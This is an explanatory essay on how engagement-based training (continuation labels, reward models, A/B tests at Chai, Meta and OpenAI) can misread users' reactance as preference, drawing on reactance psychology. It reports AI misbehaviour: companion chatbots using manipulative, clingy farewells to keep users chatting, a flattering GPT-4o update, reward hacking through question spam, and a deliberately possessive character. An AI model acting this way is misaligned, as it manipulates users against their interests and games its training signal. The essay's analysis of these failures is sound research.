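# Why engagement signals misread reactance as preference when training conversational models

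## What is assumed when continued use is read as preference?

Conversational models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and companion apps such as Replika, where people talk with an artificial friend or a fictional character. The companies that run these products log how people use them, and some use the logs to decide how the next version should behave. An engagement signal is any logged sign of use, such as a further reply, a long session or a return visit. Training on engagement signals assumes that people keep using what they like, and that what they like is usually good for them. This is often true, but one way it can fail is through reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened. A person who feels pressured may reply in order to push back, and that reply is also an engagement signal.

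*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes experiments on how chatbots handle goodbyes, in which people chatted with a companion called Jessie and then sent a farewell. Some received a role-play reply in which Jessie grabs the user by the arm and says, "No, you're not going." One person wrote back, "Are you threatening me?"

The log of that conversation has one more user message than it would if the person had left. Someone who stayed to ask Jessie for a recipe would also have added one message. A reader could tell the two transcripts apart at once, but their message counts are the same.

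### Reward models, feedback and tests

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. After this stage it can produce many plausible replies to the same message, and developers need some way to rank them. A common tool is a reward model, which is a second model that takes a conversation and a possible response and returns a score. Developers train it on past responses, each with a label that marks it as good or bad. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, built one for the companion app Chai and defined its score as a probability. In slightly simplified notation:

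R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, c)

Here r is the response, c is the conversation up to that point, and y is the label, which is 1 if the response counts as engaging and 0 otherwise. The formula does not define "engaging", so its meaning depends entirely on how the developer assigns y.

Developers can use the scores in two ways. The first is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The second, which Irvine and colleagues chose, is to leave the chatbot unchanged, draft several responses to each message, and show the user only the one with the highest score. Either way, users will see more of whatever tends to earn good labels, including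 clingy farewells if those earn them.

The labels can come from ratings or from implicit feedback. A rating is a judgment that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a number of stars. Implicit feedback is behavior recorded in the log that the user didn't intend as a judgment. A continuation label, for example, marks a response as good because the user kept talking after it. These labels are attractive largely because they are cheap and plentiful. Chai asked its users to rate only 5% of responses, whereas a log shows whether the user replied to each response, so the company can label all of them without paying annotators or interrupting anyone.

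Ratings can mislead too, because people can approve of a response that serves them badly. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update whose training included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The update flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It had looked good in tests with a small number of users, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. Still, a person who presses thumbs-up means to judge the response, which may not be true of a person who sends another message.

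Before releasing a new version widely, developers often run an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be noise must come from the version. Two common measures are the average length of a conversation and retention, the share of users who come back after a set time. Irvine and colleagues define day-X retention as the fraction of users who engage with the chatbot on the Xth day after their first conversation, and they call day 30 the typical target. If 1,000 people start on the same day and 150 of them chat again on day 30, day-30 retention is 15%.

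An A/B test is strong evidence that a change caused more replies or return visits, but no evidence of why people replied or returned. A chatbot that objects to every goodbye could win a fair test on conversation length, and a larger test would only make that result more certain.

Engagement signals can also shape a product before any user sees the new version. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that helps staff choose which candidate versions of an assistant to test live. The system includes a classifier trained to predict whether a user will start a new session within six hours. The researchers acknowledge that the label is the same whether users return because the assistant was useful or because it failed. A user who returns because the first answer was wrong therefore counts as a success, just like one who returns to continue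 a project.

### The chain from use to benefit

The idea that behavior shows what people want has a long history in economics. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices, without reference to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the simplest version of the definition: for a given person, X is at least as good as Y if and only if the person chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. Most economists did not follow Samuelson in dropping mental states. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that online platforms make a similar assumption when they model their users, since they look at what people do to learn what they want. In this looser sense, revealed preference is the assumption that what people choose shows what they prefer,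 and so what is good for them.

Treating engagement as a sign of benefit assumes that people use a product because they choose to, that they choose what they prefer, and that what they prefer benefits them. Companies seldom state these assumptions. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) explains that the company tracks daily, weekly and monthly return visits because a return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." This reasoning goes directly from use to benefit, without addressing choice or preference. The same post adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, so even one company can treat a return visit as evidence of benefit and a long session as evidence against it.

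The assumption has merits. People tend to abandon tools that are no use to them, and a developer who follows users' choices avoids deciding what is good for them. Kleinberg and colleagues also show, with a mathematical model, that the inference works for a user who decides deliberately, after each item on a platform, whether to stay. Such a user stays for as long as the platform is worthwhile, so longer sessions mean happier users. The inference becomes unreliable when something other than deliberate judgment keeps the person there.

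Developers' use of the idea also has a logical gap. Irvine and colleagues start from the explicit assumption that users who find a chatbot's responses captivating are likely to talk for longer and come back. Even if this is right, a continuation label requires the reverse, that users who talk for longer are likely to be captivated. That follows only if few people keep talking for other reasons. If annoyed users reply just as readily as delighted ones, a reply is not evidence of delight.

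Some use involves no real decision. Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one reflective. When an item appeals to the impulsive one, the user moves on to the next item before the reflective one has considered leaving. The log then records a long session in which the user rarely decided to stay. Chatting is probably less automatic than watching autoplaying videos, because the user has to type. But answering a direct question also takes little thought, and chatbots ask a lot of questions.

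Even a deliberate choice shows only how a person ranks the options available at that moment. Suppose a user says goodbye unprompted and Jessie objects. The user can now reply or leave without answering. If they reply, then by the definition above they rank replying at least as high as leaving without answering. The reply doesn't show how they rank replying against an ordinary goodbye, because the chatbot has removed that option. The user's earlier decision to stop was informative, but a continuation label records only whether they replied to the objection.

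Choices also depend on beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing a higher education, which depends on what a person expects it to bring about. If a chatbot says it has one more thing to add, a user may stay because they expect something worth hearing. Their choice shows that they wanted what they expected. If the chatbot then says nothing interesting, the extra message is still in the log.

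People sometimes choose what they do not want. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping the host will move it away. If the bowl held salad, refilling it might be right. The main point of the example is that the host is not trying to sell anything. Companies that profit from attention have an extra reason to misread their users, but a company that cared only about its users' happiness could make the same mistake if it treated consumption as preference.

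**Preference and benefit.** Finally, people can be wrong about what is good for them. Someone might sincerely want a chatbot to take their side in every quarrel and be worse off for getting it. Theories that equate welfare with getting what one wants do not easily account for misinformed or self-defeating wishes, and philosophers disagree about how to fix the theories. For judging chatbots, it is enough to define benefit as an improvement in the user's life by some stated standard other than use itself, such as whether the user finished a task, slept better or felt less lonely. If use were the standard, more engagement would count as benefit by definition.

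### Four reasons to send another message

Four motives for continued use matter most here. The first is reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966. Researchers usually measure it as anger together with negative thoughts. A user in this state might complain, correct the chatbot or insist on their right to leave.

Curiosity arises from what the economist George Loewenstein called an information gap, the difference a person feels between what they know and what they want to know. In one of the scripted farewells that De Freitas and colleagues used, the chatbot creates such a gap by saying "before you go, I want to say one more thing," and the user can close it only by staying.

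Compulsion is use that continues despite the person's considered wish to use less. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, contrasts compulsion with going back to a trusted friend because the friend adds something of value to one's life.

That last reason is benefit, the motive that engagement training is meant to capture. The user comes back because the chatbot helped and they expect it to help again. Unlike the other three motives, benefit is also an outcome. A person can come back expecting help and not get it, or keep chatting only from curiosity and learn something useful.

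These motives can easily occur together. A user whom the chatbot delays when they try to leave may be both annoyed at the delay and curious about the secret. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot late every night may feel less lonely as a result, but wish each morning that they had gone to bed instead. People also reply out of politeness or habit, so the four motives are not exhaustive.

Curiosity is often good for people. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain some lab results, reads the answer and then asks what one of the numbers means. The explanation has opened an information gap, and closing it is the help the user came for. A developer who filtered out every user message driven by curiosity would discard much of the best evidence that the chatbot was useful.

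Two users can have identical logs, with the same number of messages, the same session lengths and the same return visit on day 30, even though one was helped by the chatbot and the other was angry or could not easily stop. No calculation on those logs can distinguish the two users, and adding the same kind of entries from a million more users does not change this. Distinguishing them requires a further observation that would differ depending on the user's motive.

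Different motives for continued use probably call for different evidence. The company can detect open anger by analyzing the user's messages or by asking how the user feels right after the chatbot objects. Neither method would reveal much about compulsion, because a person can be in a good mood during a session they had resolved not to start. It would help to know what the person thinks about their use on reflection. Askell and Carlsmith apply the same test to reliance on Claude, which they consider acceptable where the person would endorse it on reflection. Measuring benefit requires comparing people's lives with and without the chatbot, for example by removing access for a random group and measuring how they fare. But this comparison yields an average, and some people can be harmed even when the average effect is positive.

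## How do replies and return visits become a training signal?

A developer can train a chatbot on engagement signals, so that it learns to produce whatever gets people to reply and return, or can compare several finished versions and release the one that people use most. Companies often do both. Of the two methods, only training can create new behavior, because a choice between finished versions can only favor behavior that one of them already has.

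### Scoring a conversation

Researchers were training chatbots on engagement signals before ChatGPT existed. For *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues built more than 40 dialogue models, put them online and collected about 45,000 exchanges with users. Users could vote a response up or down, but they voted too rarely to provide much training data. So the researchers wrote 30 reward functions that did not depend on votes, each of which turns a feature of a conversation into a number.

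Several of these functions reward engagement. One counts the words in the user's answer. Another uses the length of the whole conversation. If a conversation has N turns, turn n earns

γ^(N−n) × N

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5 and ten turns, the ninth turn earns 5 points, the eighth earns 2.5 and the first earns about 0.02. The formula therefore gives most of the credit for a long conversation to what the chatbot wrote near the end of it.

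Other functions measure signs of enjoyment. The laughter reward counts strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's message. The sentiment reward uses a model trained on Twitter posts to match emojis to text, and it is higher when the user's message resembles posts with cheerful emojis. The researchers also rewarded some of the chatbot's own behavior. A response earned half a point for a question word such as "why" and another half for a question mark, because asking questions is part of good listening.

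Jaques and colleagues compared the reward scores of upvoted and downvoted responses to find out which rewards reflected what users liked. Among the rewards based on the user's behavior, only sentiment and laughter matched the votes. Upvoted responses did not score higher on conversation length. This is fairly weak evidence against length as a sign of enjoyment, since votes were scarce and the length formula depends heavily on where in the conversation a response comes.

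The researchers then combined eight of the rewards, including the one for questions, and used reinforcement learning to maximize the total. A version trained only to maximize this total learned to make every response as long as possible and to ask nothing but questions, such as "where did you say to me?" The question reward was only a tenth of the total weight, but question marks were easy to produce. People who chatted with this version gave it an average of 8.7 points out of 35, compared with 16.0 for the original model before reinforcement learning.

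Jaques and colleagues had a remedy, which was to penalize the chatbot for drifting away from the original model. In simplified notation, training maximizes

E[r]/c − D(q‖p)

Here E[r] is the expected reward, c is a constant that sets how much the reward counts, and D measures how far the chatbot's text probabilities, q, have moved from the original model's, p. The penalty kept the chatbot's language plausible, and the best version trained with it scored 12.2. That version also drew more laughter and more cheerful messages from users than the original model. But users still rated the original higher, so training had increased these signals while making the chatbot worse to talk to. The researchers suspected that their dataset was too small and had made the chatbot repetitive.

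### Turning replies into labels

Irvine and colleagues used a much larger dataset from Chai, containing 50 million partial conversations that each end with a chatbot response. For each response, the dataset records how many messages the user sent afterwards and whether the user asked for a different one.

Their continuation label counts a response as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it in that conversation, where K is a number the developer chooses. If K is 1, only the last response in each conversation is labeled as not engaging, and if K is 2, the last two are. With K set to 2, the ninth response in a ten-turn conversation would count as a failure, although Jaques and colleagues' length formula would give it a higher reward than any response before it. Both methods are based on the idea that long conversations are good, but they credit different responses.

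The choice of K also affects which label a response gets when it annoys the user. Suppose a chatbot objects to a goodbye, and the user sends one irritated message and leaves. With K = 1 the objection gets a good label, and with K = 2 it gets a bad one. If the user argues for two messages before leaving, the objection gets a good label either way. Irvine and colleagues report that K = 2 lengthened conversations more than K = 1 did and that higher values brought no further gain. They do not report the size of the improvement, and the paper has the placeholder "X%" in its place.

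Chai users can also press a button to make the chatbot try again. The retry label marks a response as bad if the user pressed the button and as good if they didn't. This label is closer to a judgment than a continuation label is, because a user who presses the button is rejecting a particular response. It still misses users who dislike a response but put up with it or close the app.

The reward model trained on these labels had 124 million parameters in most experiments, compared with 6 billion for the chatbot. At each turn, the chatbot drafted four responses and the reward model picked the one it scored highest, a method called best-of-N selection. Training the reward model on ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, defined as the average number of messages a user sends per session. With 24 million examples, the gain was about 50%.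 Drafting sixteen responses instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14% but required more computation.

The most informative experiment compared reward models trained on different labels over thirty days. New users got either a chatbot with no reward model or one whose reward model predicted the chance that the user would continue the conversation, would not retry, or both.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
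|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The continuation label lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real. Irvine and colleagues' assumption that captivated users both talk for longer and come back more often does not fully explain this result. A developer who chose among these three versions by conversation length would have picked the one that retained the fewest users.

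According to the paper's abstract, conversation length rose by up to 70% in tests on groups of 10,000 new users, "which translates to" an increase in retention of more than 30%. But the version with the 30% gain in retention lengthened conversations by only about 17%. The largest gain in length in the results section is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different underlying chatbot. The percentages are relative to the version with no reward model, so if 150 of 1,000 new users would otherwise have come back on day 30, a 30% improvement means that about 195 did.

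Even so, the experiments show that a company with a log of conversations and a small reward model can make people talk for longer and return more often, without retraining the chatbot or asking anyone what they think of it. Irvine and colleagues planned to use the reward model to train the chatbot itself, then retrain the reward model on the resulting conversations.

### Combining human judges with user behavior

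Meta runs a loop of this kind for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the characters. The team's stated goal is to increase engagement, but they came to distrust user behavior as a direct reward, and their main reward comes from trained annotators.

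An annotator reads the character's description, the conversation so far and two possible responses, and picks the more engaging one. A preference model, which is a type of reward model, then learns to predict these choices. It gives each response a score, and training reduces the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where x is the description and conversation, y₁ is the response the annotator chose, y₂ is the one they rejected, r is the score, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 50%. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises above the other's.

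Asking annotators to compare two responses avoids some of the problems with continuation labels, since someone has read both. However, the annotators judge whether a response is engaging, which is different from whether it helps the user. They also often disagree with each other. In one experiment, the trained models matched a single annotator's choice only about 60% of the time, and just over 70% when three annotators all agreed.

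Alongside the preference model, Nie and colleagues trained models to predict what users would do. One estimates the probability that the user continues the conversation within ten minutes of a response, which is close to Chai's continuation label with K = 1 and a time limit. Others predict a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a "love" reaction or written feedback.

In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for a thumbs-up agreed closely with the preference model about which versions were better. This is some evidence that replies often do follow responses that people find engaging. Nie and colleagues nevertheless concluded that user signals are unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, because a chatbot could earn high scores without giving better responses. They give four reasons:

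- Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. A model trained on these reactions learns to favor flattery.
- Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even if it leads to a good answer later. The model therefore prefers a long answer to a question about what the user meant.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative signals from others, such as image generation. The model can predict the signal by recognizing the activity and ignoring the quality of the response.
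- The model pays too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed before the response.

The list omits users who reply because they are annoyed. The first two problems apply only to thumbs-up reactions, and a continuation label would avoid them. The other two could affect predictions of almost any user behavior.

Before each release, Nie and colleagues check how often a reward model scores the new version's responses higher than the old version's. For version 12, this win rate rose to 70.7% on conversations from the public product, where successful versions had usually stayed between 50% and 65%. On internal test conversations, it fell to 43.7%. When real users tried version 12, the share of people using the product barely changed, but they used it 2.9% less. Emoji use also rose sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards responses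 that the reward model scored too highly. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

After this, Meta kept the continuation and thumbs-up predictions but gave them a smaller role. Candidate models write several responses to a real user's message, and the predictions help rank them. If the best response scores above a threshold, it joins a set of examples that the next version is trained to imitate. User behavior still affects training, because responses that seem likely to get a reply are more likely to become examples. But training on a fixed set of responses gives the chatbot less opportunity to find new ways to raise the score.

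Meta's other safeguards mostly target unsafe content and superficial tricks. The team discards pairs of responses that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the preference model does not learn to reward length and emojis. Automatic classifiers block unsafe messages, and testers try to provoke bad behavior before each release. The team also tracks preachiness, needless refusals and repeated phrases. These are sensible checks on response quality, but none of the metrics that Nie and colleagues list measures whether using the product improved people's lives.

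### Choosing between finished versions

Meta's final test for a new version is a seven-day A/B test. The team typically assigns 10% of users to the new version and 10% to the old one, then compares two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods, such as days, in which a person used the product. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used it at all. Nie and colleagues do not specify the unit for that amount, such as messages or minutes. Of the eight versions released after the public launch, seven increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

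The team used the same kind of test to choose training methods and features. They switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm after it increased breadth by 1.5%. In another version, letting characters send unrequested pictures was the main reason for a 2.1% increase. So although Meta considers user behavior too noisy to be a direct reward, the team still uses it to choose which versions to keep and how to train the next one.

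Selecting model versions through live tests is weaker than reinforcement learning in any single round, because a training run can compare a huge number of responses while a live test compares only a few versions. If none of those versions objects when users say goodbye, the test cannot select for objecting. But small preferences can accumulate over 15 versions, each starting from what worked in the last. Meta's cumulative engagement rose steadily after launch, although Nie and colleagues caution that the model updates were not the only cause.

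OpenAI trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly on user feedback, and usage data helped it decide whether to release the update. OpenAI's account suggests that the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI says its live tests before launch looked at ratings, users' choices between two responses shown side by side, and "usage patterns."

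Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that engineers made many candidate versions for those tests and tried a handful on users. The clear winner was a version staff called HH. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered people and was too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI released it anyway, and has confirmed in its own account that it chose positive test results over the doubts of expert testers.

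The training signals on record for GPT-4o are all expressions of preference, so none of this shows that OpenAI trained it to maximize return visits. Besides the thumbs data, the model learned from side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day, according to people involved in training who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. OpenAI used return visits later, when it was deciding what to release. The flattery therefore probably came from training on what users said they liked, and the daily return figures made a flattering version look like a success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's internal review also traced the flattery to training, which had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

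OpenAI then went back to the March version, known as GG. Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included GG. The company's main reform was to the selection stage, where it promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

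### What developers say they measure

Companies differ in which engagement signals they treat as success. In an August 2025 statement, OpenAI treated return visits as evidence of usefulness but rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success. It also announced break reminders for long sessions and said it was trying to measure lasting usefulness as well as users' immediate reactions.

Later statements are similar. In January 2026, OpenAI published principles for advertising in ChatGPT. The trade publication PPC Land reported that in them the company promised it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes people as deepening their use when they use the product more often and for more kinds of tasks. The promise doesn't cover how often people use ChatGPT, so a company could keep it and still train people to open its app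 ten times a day for a minute each.

OpenAI has also set internal goals for how often people use ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" because of competition and told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. The memo shows that staff were under pressure to increase daily use, but it is not evidence that OpenAI made return visits a training reward, since a company can also meet such a goal by attracting new users.

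OpenAI has sometimes withdrawn a model that people were keen to return to. When it announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used the model every day, and that many of them were protesting. Daily users like these are among a model's best by a retention measure. But there were so few of them that losing them would hardly have changed the company's totals, so the decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI weighs return visits against other concerns.

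Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin (2026), writing for the Washington Post in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, cite two people who said that Musk championed "user active seconds" at his company xAI. This is a fine-grained measure of how long people spend talking to the chatbot Grok, the kind of measure that OpenAI disavows. The reporters also obtained the instructions for Grok's companion characters. One character, Ani, was supposed to be extremely jealous and possessive of the user. Another was supposed to "toss in a fun question or a random story" whenever the conversation stalled.

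Those instructions are part of a prompt, the text that the model reads before a conversation starts. They change the chatbot's behavior without any training, and Siddiqui and colleagues do not report that xAI used active seconds as a reward. A clingy chatbot therefore doesn't prove that its developer trained it on engagement. The developer may have told it to be clingy and kept the instruction because the usage figures looked good.

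## What is reactance, and when does it make people engage more?

A jealous AI companion such as xAI's Ani may hold a user's attention, but it also pressures them. Most research on reactance is about people who respond to pressure by ignoring advice, doing the opposite or walking away. Reactance most likely increases engagement when people instead defend their freedom by arguing.

### Brehm's theory

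Brehm, who first described reactance, assumed that people believe they are free to do certain things and hold certain opinions. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Tread on Me*, divide his theory into four steps:

1. A person has a freedom, which they know about and feel able to use.
2. Something removes the freedom, as a ban does, or merely threatens it, as an attempt at persuasion does.
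3. The person feels reactance, which is unpleasant as well as motivating.
4. The person tries to restore the freedom.

The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do the forbidden thing, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. People may also attack whoever threatened the freedom, and they often find the forbidden option more attractive afterward. If a chatbot tells a user not to text their ex, the user might text the ex, insult the chatbot, or want to text the ex more. Only the insult necessarily adds a message to the chat log.

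In an influential 1991 experiment described by Rosenberg and colleagues, Bensley and Wu gave college students messages against drinking, some worded forcefully and others more mildly. The forceful messages led students to drink more than the mild ones did. Researchers still use this basic design, comparing words such as "must" and "should" with words such as "perhaps" and "maybe."

Reactance is stronger when the threat is severe, is obviously an attempt to persuade, or seems aimed at the person. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, retell Brehm's story of a Mr. Smith, who often plays golf on Sunday afternoons. One Sunday his wife tells him he has to play because she needs him out of the house, and he loses much of his interest in golf. Similarly, a chatbot that presses a user to stay could annoy someone who had been happy to stay.

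People can feel reactance even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In an experiment with 418 people, Lu and Liang (2023) found that disagreement in an online political discussion was enough to cause it. Unexpectedly, civil disagreement had a larger effect than rude disagreement. A chatbot that politely corrects a user's mistake may therefore provoke some reactance, even if the user needs the correction.

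### Anger, negative thoughts and motives

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, and early researchers inferred it from its effects, such as a new liking for the forbidden option. In 2005 the communication researchers Dillard and Shen tested four models of what makes up reactance. The intertwined model, which treats reactance as a combination of anger and negative thoughts, fit best.

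*Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, used a typical questionnaire based on this model. Participants rated statements such as "This message makes me feel irritated" and "The thoughts I had while watching this video were mostly unfavorable," and their average rating was their reactance score. Separate statements, such as "The message tried to make a decision for me," measured whether they felt a threat to their freedom.

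Later work supports the intertwined model. A 2013 meta-analysis by Rains of 20 studies, with 4,942 participants in total, favored it. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) tested the order of events with 955 people. The predicted sequence, in which people first perceive a threat and then feel reactance, explained the data better than the alternatives.

These questionnaires measure state reactance, a response to one message. Other scales measure trait reactance, a person's general tendency to respond this way, using statements such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me." A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot's response annoyed someone needs a state measure. Trait scales can help predict who will be annoyed, but critics suspect that they measure only emotion.

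State scales have a similar problem. Brehm defined reactance as a motive, but Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, point out that this remains largely an assumption because the scales measure feelings and thoughts. A user who has received three wrong train times would probably score high on anger and negative thoughts without feeling any less free. The scales' questions about threats to freedom help distinguish such cases from reactance, whereas signs of anger in a transcript do not.

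If reactance is a drive to assert oneself, it should weaken once people have done so. Schumpe and Leander describe experiments in which some participants could give their opinion of a decoy object before they evaluated an advertised product. These participants reported less reactance to the product and liked it more than those who had no such chance. This makes sense if giving an opinion satisfies the drive, but the experiments did not measure whether participants felt that they had asserted themselves.

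### How strong the effects are

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 results from research on health messages, with 10,658 participants in total. The results generally fit the theory but varied considerably between studies, partly with the participants' age and gender.

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a set of meta-analyses covering 33 studies, found that forceful language was correlated with anger (r = .21) and negative thoughts (r = .17), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who were angrier or had more negative thoughts were less persuaded (r = −.23 and −.18, respectively).

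These effects are modest. A correlation of −.23 means that anger accounts for about 5% of the variation in persuasion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). If anger were the only link between forceful language and persuasion, the two would correlate at about −.05 (.21 × −.23). Training that compares millions of responses could still pick up differences this small, but the studies measured persuasion, not whether angry people keep talking.

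### Arguing or leaving

If reactance makes people reject a message, annoyed users should leave, and some evidence suggests they do. Fitzsimons and Lehmann cite earlier research by Fitzsimons on out-of-stock products, which also restrict a customer's choice. When a shopper's favorite option was unavailable, the likelihood of switching to another store on the next visit rose by 53%. Naab's *The Impact of Giving Feedback in Online Discussions* similarly found that people who received disapproving replies to their comments were less willing to continue participating.

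The economist Albert Hirschman studied when dissatisfied people complain instead of leaving. In a 1970 book, he distinguished exit, in which a customer stops buying, from voice, in which the customer tries to get the company to change. He assumed that exit is usually free and that voice takes effort. Hirschman (1974) revisited the book in the essay *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* and concluded that he had underrated voice.

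One reason people complain before leaving is that leaving can mean starting again. A firm that has spent time and money teaching a supplier to make a special part would have to teach a new one, so it has good reason to complain first. A user who has spent months telling a companion chatbot about their life would similarly have to start again with another chatbot.

Complaining can also be rewarding in itself. Hirschman was thinking of political protest, which some people find deeply fulfilling, but telling off a pushy chatbot may be satisfying in a smaller way. Finally, complaints are useful when neither side knows exactly what would meet the need. Hirschman suggests that a patient with a vague health problem should help the doctor work it out rather than switch doctors at the first disappointment. Likewise, a user who tells a chatbot that it edited the wrong file is dissatisfied, but replying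 is a sensible way to get help.

Objecting takes unusually little effort in a chat because the text box is already open, a reply takes seconds, and the chatbot nearly always answers. Leaving is easy too, so whether a user objects or leaves may depend on which freedom is under threat. When a chatbot tells a user what to eat or think, arguing is a natural way to reject the instruction, while closing the app leaves it unanswered. But if the chatbot tries to stop the user from leaving, the user can restore that freedom by leaving. If so, reactance should add more messages to disputes about advice than to goodbyes, although some people do reply angrily to a manipulative farewell.

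This kind of engagement should usually be brief. The user objects to the chatbot or corrects it, feels they have made their point, and leaves, perhaps avoiding the chatbot afterwards. Replying may itself restore some sense of freedom. *Can Interactive Media Attenuate Psychological Reactance to Health Messages?* (2022), an experiment with 179 people, found that commenting on a health message was associated with a stronger sense of agency, and that people with a stronger sense of agency were more inclined to follow the message's advice. So some users may like a chatbot better after talking back to it.

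A chatbot that keeps pressuring a user could prolong an argument. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a proposed "reactive spiral," in which a person who is still annoyed by one threat reacts more strongly to the next. People who repeatedly fail to restore a freedom may give up and stop feeling reactance, but they could keep chatting without showing any anger in their messages.

Reactance should therefore typically appear in the logs as a few extra messages now and fewer return visits later. The results at Chai partly fit this pattern, since continuation labels increased conversation length more than retention. But retention still rose, whereas widespread avoidance would have lowered it, and nobody measured how those users felt.

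A stable number of users would not prove that they are content, either. Hirschman noted that dissatisfied customers may switch back and forth between equally bad suppliers. Each supplier then gains customers as fast as it loses them, so none can detect the discontent from its sales.

The text of a conversation contains more clues, but they are easy to miss. In *Typography and Cartography of Reactance*, researchers at LMU Munich showed people made-up Instagram posts about climate change, some of which used strong language and moral pressure, and invited them to comment. They sorted the comments into eight types. Some were pure abuse, such as "This is the stupidest idea ever," but others changed the subject, argued angrily but stuck to the facts, or offered constructive criticism. A classifier that looked only for insults would miss much of this. Because the researchers invited the comments,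 the experiment does not show how often annoyed people reply unprompted.

### More choices, less satisfaction

Fitzsimons and Lehmann ran four experiments in which reactance increased a behavior that a company could easily mistake for preference. In the first, 130 students read descriptions of four planned granola bars. One of the most attractive, bar C, had a taste score of 9 out of 10 and 220 calories. Some students then read that a health and fitness magazine strongly recommended C, and others read that it strongly recommended against C.

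When the students had to pick one bar, 71% chose C after the magazine's recommendation and 93% after its warning. The same warning from someone in a shopping mall taste test had no such effect, and 59% chose C. Each group had only about 16 students, so these percentages are imprecise, but the later experiments found the same pattern.

But students who had read the magazine's warning were less satisfied with the decision process than those who had read its recommendation, with average ratings of 4.7 and 8.8 out of 10. A company that saw only the orders would conclude that the warning had made people like the bar more.

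The second experiment tested whether reactance was the cause. Ninety students read about the same bars, and some learned that any free sample they received would be picked at random. These students had no real choice that the magazine could threaten. After a warning, only 44% of them chose C, compared with 95% of those who expected to receive the bar they picked.

In that experiment, the students who had a real choice and read the warning were the least satisfied group but the most confident that they had chosen well, with an average confidence of 9.5 out of 10. If the researchers had asked only whether the students had made the right choice, they would have missed the students' annoyance.

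In the fourth experiment, 99 students chose between cars. When the magazine Car and Driver warned against the most attractive one, 92% of students with high trait reactance chose it anyway, compared with about half of those with low trait reactance.

These experiments support the claim that reactance can raise a behavior while lowering satisfaction, but they are weaker evidence about chatbots. The satisfaction questions were about the experience of deciding, so the students may have been happy with bar C itself. Choosing a granola bar is also different from continuing a conversation with the source of the advice. Fitzsimons and Lehmann suspected that unwelcome recommendations might turn customers against a retailer, but they did not measure whether anyone would consult the magazine again.

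### Irritating but interesting

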